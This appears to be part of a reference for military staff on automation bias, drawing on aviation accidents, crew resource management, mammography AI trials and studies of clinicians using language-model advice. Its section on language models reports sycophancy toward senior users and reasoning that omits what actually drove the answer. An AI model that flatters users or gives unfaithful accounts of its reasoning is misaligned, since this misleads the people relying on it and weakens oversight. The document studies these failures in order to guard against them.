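Airbus and Boeing have taught pilots to expect different things from automation. An Airbus normally prevents its pilot from exceeding certain limits, while a Boeing warns the pilot but allows an override, according to CSET. Both manufacturers have excellent safety records, and CSET concludes that either approach can work if design, training and operations all follow it consistently. But a pilot who moved from an Airbus to a Boeing and expected it to work the same way might rely on protection that isn't there.

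That protection can also disappear within a single flight. Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic in 2009 when ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which is when the wings lose lift. One pilot kept raising the nose, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people aboard. CSET notes that the many alerts made the situation very hard to recognize, and that automation had made stalls rare. The pilots had little experience of how an Airbus behaves without its usual protections.

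Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could not have had an accurate mental model of the aircraft, because Boeing had left the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) out of the manuals. MCAS pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor was wrong and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The two crashes killed 346 people. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic system from trimming the nose down, but it did not stop MCAS, so a mental model that was correct for those aircraft was wrong for the MAX.

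CSET suggests that the design may have violated Boeing's own principle of designing for pilots' past training and experience. It also quotes the NTSB's finding that pilots on the two accident flights and an earlier Lion Air flight did not respond as Boeing had assumed. More of the usual training would not have helped, since the instructors did not know about MCAS either. Disclosure alone did not prevent the second crash. Boeing issued a warning after the first, and the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches that the procedure called for but still could not regain control. When the aircraft was allowed to fly again, the FAA required pilots to practice in a simulator first.

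### Explanations in place of a mental model

A doctor can't study the inside of a diagnostic program the way a pilot studies an autothrottle. Ong and colleagues argue that clinicians need only an operational understanding, such as knowing which factors raised a patient's risk score. The RSNA, a society of radiologists, quotes a researcher who suggests teaching users how the system reasons. Software developers offer a quicker alternative, a program that explains each result as it gives it. If this worked, a doctor could judge the program's advice without learning much about the program beforehand.

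The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study published in JAMA in 2023. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 states written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians first judged two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a normal model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

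Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0 percent accurate. The normal model raised this by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Explanations recovered only about two points of the loss from the biased model, which could easily be chance. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so explanations could still provide a worthwhile benefit, but not one close to offsetting the full 11.3-point loss.

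Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, pointed out that clinicians have to understand the explanation. Suppose a model has learned to diagnose pneumonia in anyone whose bones look old. A heatmap might highlight the ribs, but a doctor would have to know that models learn such shortcuts to see the error. So the explanation helps only people who already have some of the understanding of the model that it was supposed to replace.

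Heatmaps did better in the mammography study, where they roughly halved how often the six radiologists followed altered recommendations. According to AuntMinnieEurope, they also cut the share of cases in which radiologists wrongly changed a correct first reading from 33.9 to 17.2 percent. One reason may be that the researchers had altered the recommendations but not the model. If the heatmaps still reflected the model's original analysis, they could contradict the altered advice. In the JAMA experiment, the highlighted areas came from the biased model itself. Mistakes in real use are more like that model's mistakes.

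Reviewers have found little good evidence elsewhere. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent without AI and 87.7 percent with it. With highlighted images as well, it was 88.5 percent, but that further gain was not statistically significant.

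Language models can provide written explanations for their advice, which seem more useful than a colored patch on an X-ray. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

| Advice | First diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong first diagnoses that radiologists followed |
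|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this in comparison with the ranked list, but not with the plain diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the plain diagnosis with hardly any explanation. They accepted slightly more of the correct diagnoses, but they also received better advice, because GPT-4 got one more case right when it wrote out its reasoning. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness, but it was no longer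 significant among cases in which all three kinds of advice were right or all were wrong.

The result for ranked lists is the worrying one for military planning, because software for staff officers often offers several courses of action in order. Radiologists with a list followed a wrong first choice more than twice as often as the others did, even though a list of five seems to invite comparison. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can seem complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. An instructor could have officers write down at least one of their own courses of action before they open the model's list.

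*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether citations are safer than reasoning because a reader can check them. The study used CORA, a system that searches medical texts, answers a question and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer, and judged whether each source supported that answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

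When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians who thought that none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought that at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supporting citations at random. A physician who was already leaning towards CORA's answer may have been more likely to judge that a source supported it, so the citation may not have caused the change of mind.

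The physicians had reason to pay attention to the sources. CORA was right on 92.9 percent of questions when a majority of physicians found a supporting source, and on 65.8 percent when they did not. Teaching officers to open the citations will therefore help, but the mistakes that remain will tend to be convincing. Officers also need to ask whether the source applies to their problem and whether it is still current, since Monday's stock report in the trucking exercise was out of date.

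### What officers can learn about a language model

Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, argues that radiologists should understand a model's origin, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, how it fails on local patients, and how it affects their own perception. Staff officers need similar knowledge. They don't need to know the mathematics, but they should know what information the model had when it wrote an answer and what in their own request could have changed that answer.

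*Sources.* A language model can draw on patterns from its training data, documents the user attaches, and search results. Chanda and colleagues tested five models on questions from case reports published after the models' training had ended. Searching the medical literature raised Llama 4's accuracy from 51.3 to 62.2 percent and GPT-5's from 77.1 to 80.5 percent. These figures cover only the 44 percent of questions for which the system rated the evidence it found as sufficient. An officer should therefore know whether the tool searched, which collections it could reach, and that a search may find too little.

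*Context limits.* A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and some tools drop or summarize the excess. A model may also overlook something well within the limit. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models used information less reliably when it was in the middle of a long input than near the beginning or end. Newer models handle long documents much better, so instructors should test the model their officers use.

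Two officers who ask for the same thing in different words can get different answers. GPT-4's first diagnosis was correct in 13 to 16 of the 20 radiology cases, depending on what kind of answer the prompt asked for. Twenty cases are too few to show that one prompt was better, but a doctor who used only one prompt would not have known that the answers varied.

*Agreement with the user.* Models tend to go along with their users' opinions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making (2026)* reports that models tended to resist junior clinicians but were more willing to follow senior ones, even when those clinicians were wrong. An invented clinician's opinion in favor of a wrong answer reversed about 30 percent of the models' initially correct decisions. This could be a serious problem in a headquarters, where a prompt may well mention which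 course of action the general prefers.

An instructor can demonstrate all four in an afternoon.

| Property | Demonstration | What officers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Ask about a road closure with and without the latest engineers' report attached | Record which documents the model had |
| Context limits | Move one bridge restriction to different places in a 200-page file | Give the model shorter sections and ask about each |
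| Wording | Have ten officers request the same estimate in their own words | Repeat important questions in a different form |
| Agreement | Ask which route is better, then ask again and say that the commander prefers the worse one | Leave the commander's preference out of the first request |

A mental model like this helps even an officer who can't tell good answers from bad ones. He may never notice that the system's answer has shifted toward the general's view, but he can prevent it by not mentioning the general. A bare warning about automation bias is less useful because it only prompts him to be suspicious after the answer has arrived.

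The instructor could test whether the lesson has worked by showing officers a new request and asking them to predict what will go wrong or how a given change would affect the answer. He would then run the request several times and compare the results with their predictions. Officers who can define sycophancy but don't expect the general's preference to affect the answer have learned little more than the definition.

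### No mode display

A language model's screen may show the model's name, the attached documents and whether search is on. Officers should read these settings as pilots read mode labels, and copy them to the top of a draft for the next reader. But the settings only show what the user has made available to the model, so they are closer to the cockpit's control panel than to its mode display. For example, an attached report may have had no influence on a paragraph about bridges. A supplier can also change the hidden instructions that accompany every request, and officers may know as little about the change as 737 MAX pilots knew about MCAS.

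No label shows whether a sentence written by generative AI came from an attached document, came from training data or has no particular source. Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether such systems can have limits and warnings like those of cockpit automation.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what determined the answer, so it is an unreliable substitute for the missing display. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Officers could therefore read a careful argument for the general's preferred route without learning that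 the model recommended it because the prompt mentioned the general.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) compares a model's explanation with its internal activity. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. The answer and the arithmetic in the explanation were both correct, but the model had not used that method.

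Newer models have replaced all of these, and their reasoning may be more or less accurate. Until someone has tested the model that officers are using, instructors should not teach them to read its reasoning as a record of how it reached the answer. Asking the model to explain a recommendation is also not a way of stepping down to simpler automation, because the explanation is more output from the same system. An officer who can't follow a recommendation should ask only for the facts behind it and the page each appears on, then open those pages. If he is still confused, he should write that part of the plan himself.

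An officer can still use the model's stated reasoning as a list of claims to check against the source documents, regardless of how the model arrived at its recommendation.

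## Adding a second person: flight crews and double reading

Instruction, practice with failures and a better mental model are all meant to make one person harder to mislead. Airlines and breast-screening programs also add a second person, hoping that one will catch what the other misses. How well this works depends on why the first person missed the problem. His colleague may well notice it if he was busy with the radio, but probably not if both of them were waiting for the aid to raise an alarm.

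### The chance that both miss

Suppose each of two people misses a share *p* of all problems. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one person's miss tells you nothing about whether the other missed the same problem, and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The chance that both miss a given problem is

*p² + ρp(1 − p)*

The first term is the chance that both people miss a problem if their misses are independent, and the second is the amount the correlation adds. If each person misses 20 percent of problems and their misses are independent, both will miss 4 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 percent. With a correlation of 1, both miss the same 20 percent, so the second person catches nothing that the first missed.

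Two people's misses can be correlated even if they never speak. Suppose half of all problems are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each person independently misses 40 percent of the rest. Each misses 20 percent of all problems. They both miss the same 16 percent of the difficult problems, which is 8 percent of all problems, so the correlation between their misses is 0.25. An automated aid is likely to raise it further if both people use the same display. When the aid is silent, both have the same reason to relax, and when it raises a false alarm, both read the same message.

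Working with others can also make each person less careful, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes and made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. If having a partner raises each person's miss rate from 20 to 30 percent, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, then both will miss the same problem 19.5 percent of the time. One careful person working alone would miss 20 percent.

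Some other research found that people perform better with others present. The psychologist Robert Zajonc theorized that an audience or a partner strengthens whatever a person is already inclined to do. A partner might therefore make a vigilant pilot more vigilant, but might also make a pilot who habitually follows the computer do so faster.

A partner who notices a problem still has to say so and be believed. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the pilot in charge misses 20 percent of problems and both pilots miss 12 percent, so the co-pilot alone notices the other 8 percent. If he defers to rank and gets only half of these corrected, the crew fails on 16 percent. Teaching him to speak up could lower that to 12 percent at best. To get close to 4 percent, the two pilots' misses would have to be nearly independent of each other.

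### Pairs of students and crews of pilots

The NASA-funded experiment that tested instruction about automation bias also compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. In each pair, one student acted as pilot and did all the steering and button-pressing. The co-pilot had to help watch the gauges and the map, and was also given 75 two-digit multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's radio and navigation work. Having a partner made no significant difference to either omission or commission errors.

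Skitka does not give separate averages for pairs and individuals, but her overall figures are enough to rule out independent checking. Students averaged 1.85 omission errors out of six. If partners had missed events independently, and a pair made an error only when both partners missed the event, that average would imply about 2.6 errors for students working alone and 1.1 for pairs. That gap is about four times its standard error, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected it. The same calculation for commission errors gives a similar result.

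However, a reduction of half an error could easily have gone unnoticed. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) therefore slightly overstates the result in describing pairs and individuals as "equally likely" to make both kinds of error.

The multiplication problems may explain part of the result. Someone working out 47 times 86 isn't watching a gauge, and each gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. A co-pilot with nothing else to do might have caught more of the abnormal readings. But real co-pilots have other work, and so do the staff officers who would review a colleague's plan.

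*Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, 2001) reports that automation bias persisted in NASA's parallel study of professional crews, as did pilots' false memories of signs of fire. The study had no comparison group of single pilots, so it shows that two professionals can make these errors together but not how many errors the second pilot prevented.

Neither training about automation bias nor a prompt to verify had any effect on the professional crews. Explaining the bias had reduced students' commission errors, but the lack of effect on professionals weakens the already modest case for lecturing officers about it.

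### Crew resource management

Airlines knew long before these experiments that a crew member could notice a problem and still fail to prevent an accident. In December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members knew fuel was running low and mentioned it, but did not press him hard enough to land. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

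Crew resource management (CRM) teaches crews to communicate, share tasks, challenge one another and cross-check. Shively, Lachter and colleagues trace it to a series of accidents that investigators had blamed on the crew. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United began teaching CRM soon afterward.

Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm describe the first two decades of CRM in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*. Early courses included games unrelated to flying, and some pilots dismissed the courses as charm school. Later courses focused more on aviation and included flight attendants, dispatchers and mechanics, and eventually airlines built CRM into technical training and checklists. By then some pilots could describe it only as training to help them work together better, which suggests they had forgotten it was supposed to catch errors.

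In the cockpit, one pilot flies and the other monitors. The monitoring pilot compares the instruments with what the aircraft should be doing, and usually also handles the radio and reads the checklists. If the speed or rate of descent goes outside agreed limits, the monitoring pilot calls it out in standard words, and the flying pilot has to respond. Many airlines tell the monitoring pilot to take control if two such calls get no proper answer, because the flying pilot may be incapacitated.

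Crews also learn a pattern for raising concerns that no standard call covers. The speaker addresses the other person, states the concern and the evidence, proposes an action and asks for agreement. On Flight 173, a crew member might have said: "Captain, I'm worried about the fuel. We have 15 minutes left. I think we should land now. Do you agree?" A junior pilot may find this easier than finding his own words, because he is following a procedure rather than criticizing his captain.

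### What evaluations of CRM have found

Reviewers usually sort the evidence on CRM by whether trainees liked the course, whether it changed their attitudes and knowledge, whether they behaved differently, and whether the organization became safer. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) did this for 28 evaluations in aviation, medicine, offshore oil production and other fields.

The evidence on attitudes is mostly favorable. O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, summarize several reviews and a meta-analysis, which found that trainees liked CRM courses and that the courses improved attitudes and knowledge. But *Outcomes of Crew Resource Management Training* reports that some participants came out with worse attitudes than before, depending on their personality and on group dynamics. Improvements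 can also fade, even with refresher courses.

The reviews also found that trainees behaved differently, for example by coordinating better as a team. This evidence is more relevant to automation bias, but the individual studies are often small and short. Earlier studies of the US Navy's course had about 49 participants on average and tested them immediately after training.

The evidence on accidents is much weaker. Reviews covering several industries found too little evidence to say whether CRM makes organizations safer, although a review of military courses concluded that the training reduced mishaps. Of two earlier studies of naval aviation, one reported fewer mishaps caused by aircrew error and the other found no effect.

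O'Connor and colleagues then evaluated the Navy's course more thoroughly. They examined 51,570 survey responses, the attitudes of 553 aviators, 172 responses to a knowledge test, and mishaps from 1997 to 2007. The aviators generally knew the material and had positive attitudes. About 83 percent of survey responses agreed that the squadron's CRM program was improving performance and safety. But respondents were slightly more positive about the survey's questions as a whole (85.3 percent), so their agreement about the program may have reflected general goodwill. There was no good evidence that the training had affected the mishap rate.

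That doesn't show that CRM fails to prevent accidents. The Navy trains every aviator, so the evaluation had no untrained group for comparison. Mishaps are also rare enough for chance to hide a real improvement. If crew errors cause an average of 20 mishaps a year, the yearly count will usually vary between 11 and 29 by chance alone. Even if a course prevented a fifth of these mishaps, the effect would be hard to detect for several years.

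Medicine has a similar gap. In *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014) found that CRM training had large effects on acute-care teams' knowledge and behavior and a small effect on their attitudes, but they found insufficient evidence that it improved results for patients.

Military rank could make CRM harder to use, because juniors have to challenge people who command them. In a survey of 272 Navy divers that O'Connor and colleagues cite, junior divers said they were more willing to speak up than senior ones did. That is encouraging, though saying so on a questionnaire is easier than interrupting a senior officer. The Navy also has a version of CRM for the teams that steer its ships, whose work is perhaps closer to that of a headquarters. O'Connor's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Bridge Resource Management Training* evaluated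 that course by its effect on attitudes and knowledge, so it can't show whether the teams caught more errors.

On this evidence, a headquarters could reasonably expect CRM to help an officer voice an objection he already has. The evaluations give much less reason to expect it to help him notice a mistake in an automated aid's output.

### Two readers for one image

A radiologist reading screening mammograms may review images from more than a hundred healthy women for every woman with cancer. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists interpret the same images. They can work independently, without knowing each other's conclusions, or sequentially, with the second able to see the first's result. Sequential reading is quicker to organize, but a radiologist who knows that a colleague saw nothing may look less carefully, which makes the two more likely to miss the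 same cancers.

Independent readers disagree more often, so a program needs a rule for settling disagreements. Suppose each of two radiologists wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy women and their false alarms are independent. If the program recalled every woman either one flagged, it would recall 9.75 percent of healthy women. Most programs instead send disagreements to a third reader or a discussion, which can also discard correct findings. The second reader's value therefore depends partly on how well people resolve disagreements.

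In the 1990s, companies began selling computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2008) tested in Britain whether the software could replace a second reader. One radiologist with the software found 198 of 227 cancers, and two radiologists without it found 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women for further tests, 3.9 percent compared with 3.4 percent.

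The software did less well in ordinary American practice, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, analyzed more than 600,000 examinations. Radiologists found 85.3 percent of cancers with the software and 87.3 percent without it. The 107 radiologists who had worked both ways found 83.3 percent with it and 89.6 percent without. This difference would be expected if they had come to neglect areas the software had not marked, but the patients were not randomly selected for its use, so there may be other reasons.

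### AI as one of the readers

Newer programs use machine learning, and some can determine how many people look at an image. The largest randomized test is the Swedish MASAI trial, which assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or screening with AI.

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, by Conti, Capetti and colleagues, describes how the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists looked at the images first without the AI's marks and then with any marks showing. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination, but the reading was not blinded. The trial therefore doesn't show how the AI would compare with fully independent double reading.

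AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers and reduced the number of readings by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, give these figures:

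| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent less common to 18 percent more common. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and they did, but they did not show that it was better. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), but this comparison was only descriptive.

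In another large program, in Stockholm, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system each assess the mammograms of 55,581 women, and held a discussion if any of the three flagged an examination. One radiologist and the AI would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists. The AI in that pairing replaced a radiologist instead of advising one.

Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites in Germany, where radiologists could choose whether to use AI. The software labeled some examinations as normal in advance. It also had a safety net, an alert that appeared only after a radiologist had judged an examination normal that the software had rated highly suspicious. Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. Because radiologists chose when to use the AI, the study is weaker evidence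 than a randomized trial. The safety net is still a useful idea, because it lets people make their own judgment before they see the AI's result.

### Why higher detection isn't less automation bias

None of these totals shows how radiologists behaved when the AI was wrong. In an invented example with overall sensitivity close to that in the MASAI trial, the AI marks 80 of 100 cancers and leaves 20 unmarked.

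| Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80 that the AI marks | 60 | 76 |
| 20 that the AI does not mark | 14 | 5 |
| All 100 | 74 | 81 |

With the AI, radiologists find seven more cancers overall. But they miss 15 of the 20 cancers the AI leaves unmarked, instead of six, so their omission errors more than double. A hospital might accept that trade, but it would be wrong to conclude that its radiologists had learned to resist automation bias.

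The rise in sensitivity in the MASAI trial also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Working backward from the published figures, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Screening with AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore have been found after the interval the trial covered, or perhaps never. Some cancers grow too slowly to harm the patient. Conti and colleagues note a concern about overdiagnosis and summarize an early analysis in which 22 of the 41 additional cancers had not yet spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began.

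To look for automation bias, researchers could run the same AI on the comparison group's mammograms after the trial and compare how often radiologists in each group missed cancers that the AI left unmarked. But most of those examinations had one reader in the AI group and two in the comparison group, so any difference would combine the effect of relying on the AI with the effect of having one fewer reader.

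One step in the MASAI procedure, looking at the images without the AI's marks, may be a safeguard. Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist interviewed for AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), found that a wrong AI result can lead radiologists into errors on images they had read correctly without it. He suggests having them read each image before they see the AI's result and again afterward, which takes longer. But his study of this arrangement measured how mock jurors assigned blame for a missed diagnosis, and he says its effect on accuracy needs more research.

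### Several sections using one model

A headquarters already has many second readers. The intelligence, operations and logistics sections all contribute to a plan, and a senior officer reviews it before the commander does. If they all use the same language model, they may share its errors.

The aid in this reference's first example is wrong about 10 percent of roads, and its users follow 60 percent of its wrong answers. If three sections ask it about the same road, get the same answer, and independently decide whether to believe it, all three will be wrong together in 0.1 × 0.6³, or about 2.2 percent of cases. If the three sections had aids whose errors were independent, all three would be wrong in (0.1 × 0.6)³, or about 0.02 percent of cases. Sharing one aid therefore makes a unanimous mistake a hundred times as likely. The commander can't tell the difference, because he sees three sections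 agree in both cases.

Giving each section a different model would help less than this suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

A reviewer who begins with the model's draft is also not an independent reader. He is like a radiologist who has seen a colleague's result, except that the draft is more persuasive than the word "normal". He will probably check the draft's statements and assume they cover the questions that matter. In the earlier truck exercise, a reviewer who starts with the source documents will already have noted the limit on the bridge when he reads the draft that omits it.

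### A review procedure for a staff

A headquarters could combine medicine's independent first reading with the assigned roles, callouts and challenges from CRM. The procedure below would suit a plan that people's lives depend on, but would be far too slow for routine correspondence.

| Step | Origin | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The chief of staff names a drafter and a reviewer from different sections, and frees the reviewer from other work. | Flying and monitoring pilots | Whether an undistracted reviewer catches more errors; the student co-pilots all had arithmetic to do |
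| The reviewer reads the main source documents, without the model, and lists the constraints and the facts that could sink the plan. | Independent double reading; the look without marks in MASAI | Whether the list exposes omissions in a draft plan |
| The drafter names the statements on which the plan depends and the page that supports each. The reviewer opens the page and reads the figure back. | Callouts | Whether reading back works for prose as it does for instruments |
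| The reviewer compares his list with the draft and states each objection with its evidence and a proposed change. | Structured challenge | Whether officers will do this to a superior's draft |
| The drafter answers from a source document. If they still disagree after two attempts, a third officer who has not used the model decides. | The two-call rule; a third reader | Whether the third officer tends to side with the draft |

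Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on a staff using a language model. The first reading has the most direct case because it aims to reduce the correlation between misses, but the MASAI trial tested that step only as part of a larger package. The evidence for the structured challenge comes from CRM, which has better results on behavior but lacks evidence on accidents.

In the truck exercise, a proper challenge would be: "The draft moves 200 trucks over the bridge in eight hours. The engineers' notice allows 160. I recommend spreading the move over two nights. Do you agree?" The drafter shouldn't settle the matter by asking the model, because its answer may just repeat his view.

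The reviewer can be wrong too. He may be working from an older document, or remove a correct statement because he dislikes it, so the staff should record which objections proved correct. If reviewers are judged only by the number of objections they raise, they will soon raise more of them, whether or not the objections are sound.

A staff can measure how independent its reviewers are with seeded errors. Suppose two officers separately review drafts containing 50 of them. Each misses 15, or 30 percent, and 12 of the errors, or 24 percent, get past both. Rearranging the formula gives

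*ρ = (0.24 − 0.30²) / (0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.71*

so the second officer has lowered the share of missed errors only from 30 to 24 percent. The headquarters could then have one of the two read the sources before the draft. If that reduced the correlation to 0.2 and left each officer's own miss rate unchanged, about 13 percent of errors would get past both.

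## Checking against independent information

Two careful officers will both approve an impassable bridge if the only report they can consult lists it as passable. A second person adds attention, but often no new information. An independent cross-check does add information, because it compares the aid's output with something that comes from neither the aid nor its sources. A pilot makes such a check when he reads the temperature gauge after a fire warning. If an officer asks a language model whether it is sure of a figure, the check isn't independent, because the answer comes from the same model. If he opens the report that the model took the figure from, he can catch a copying mistake, but not a mistake in the report itself.

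### What a check needs

A check needs a source of information separate from the aid, and it has to be easy enough that people will do it. It also has to give a clearly different answer when the aid is wrong, and it has to finish while someone can still change the decision.

A source is independent only if it is unaffected by whatever caused the aid's error. An Airbus A330 measures its speed with three sets of probes, but ice like that met by Air France Flight 447 can block all three. Airlines teach crews who doubt their airspeed to set a nose angle and engine power that normally produce a safe speed. The readings for angle and power don't come from the speed probes.

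| Condition | Engine-fire warning | AI result on a mammogram | Bridge capacity in a staff draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate source | A temperature gauge with its own sensor | A further test, such as a biopsy; the image is what the AI analyzed | An inspection, or a report that the model did not use |
| Cost | A couple of seconds | Under a minute for another look, days for a biopsy | Minutes to open a report, hours for an inspection |
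| Contradiction if the aid is wrong | The temperature is normal | Often faint on the image, usually clear from a biopsy | Clear if the report gives a figure, absent if it omits the bridge |
| Time to act | Enough for a glance | Enough for more tests, once somebody suspects cancer | Until the column leaves |

A radiologist can quickly check the AI's reading against the image, but the AI used the same image. A biopsy would provide independent information, but doctors order one only when they already suspect something, so nobody does one if the AI marks nothing and the radiologist agrees. Military staff have a similar problem. Officers can open a report in minutes, but the model may have already used the same report, and a headquarters can send engineers to inspect only a few bridges. A report that gives no weight limit is also ambiguous, because the bridge may have no limit or nobody may have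 measured it.

### Evidence in plain view

People may follow faulty automation even when they have a good source to check it against. Students in the NASA experiments followed most of the false prompts even though accurate gauges on the same screen contradicted them, and experienced mammogram readers have since made a similar mistake.

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with prompts from a commercial program. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cases in which the program had missed the cancer and 14 in which it had marked something suspicious in a woman without cancer.

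On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. A typical reader found ten of these cancers alone, and five or six with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for the drop. That is the smallest value an exact version of the researchers' test can produce with ten readers, and it would mean that all ten did worse with the AI.

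False prompts did not make the readers more likely to see cancer where there was none. The readers correctly cleared a median of 39 percent of those 14 women with the AI, compared with 21 percent without it. The prompts came with suspicion scores, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three prompts, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 percent. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall working alone, but only two did with the AI.

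Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to recall anybody by the second session, which would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Everyone read without AI first, so the order of the sessions could have contributed. But *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, which suggests that the AI had its own effect.

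The readers did look less with AI, making 0.44 fixations a second on the missed cancers instead of 0.47. Their fixations also became slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie reports this for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports it for the cases with false prompts. A 6 percent drop in fixation rate seems too small to explain why readers using AI missed nearly half the cancers they had found alone. They probably looked at some of the tumors and dismissed them, much as some students in the Berlin simulation opened the right readings but did not take them in.

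Looking less at some areas can save effort when the AI has marked the right places. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. In the British study, the AI was wrong in 28 of 60 cases, far more often than a clinic would tolerate, and the readers had little experience of using AI. The study is good evidence that an AI's failure to mark a visible cancer can cause experts to miss it, but its percentages can't be used to predict how many cancers a clinic would miss.

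In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists made commission errors with the image in view. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent, so experience helped but did not prevent the errors.

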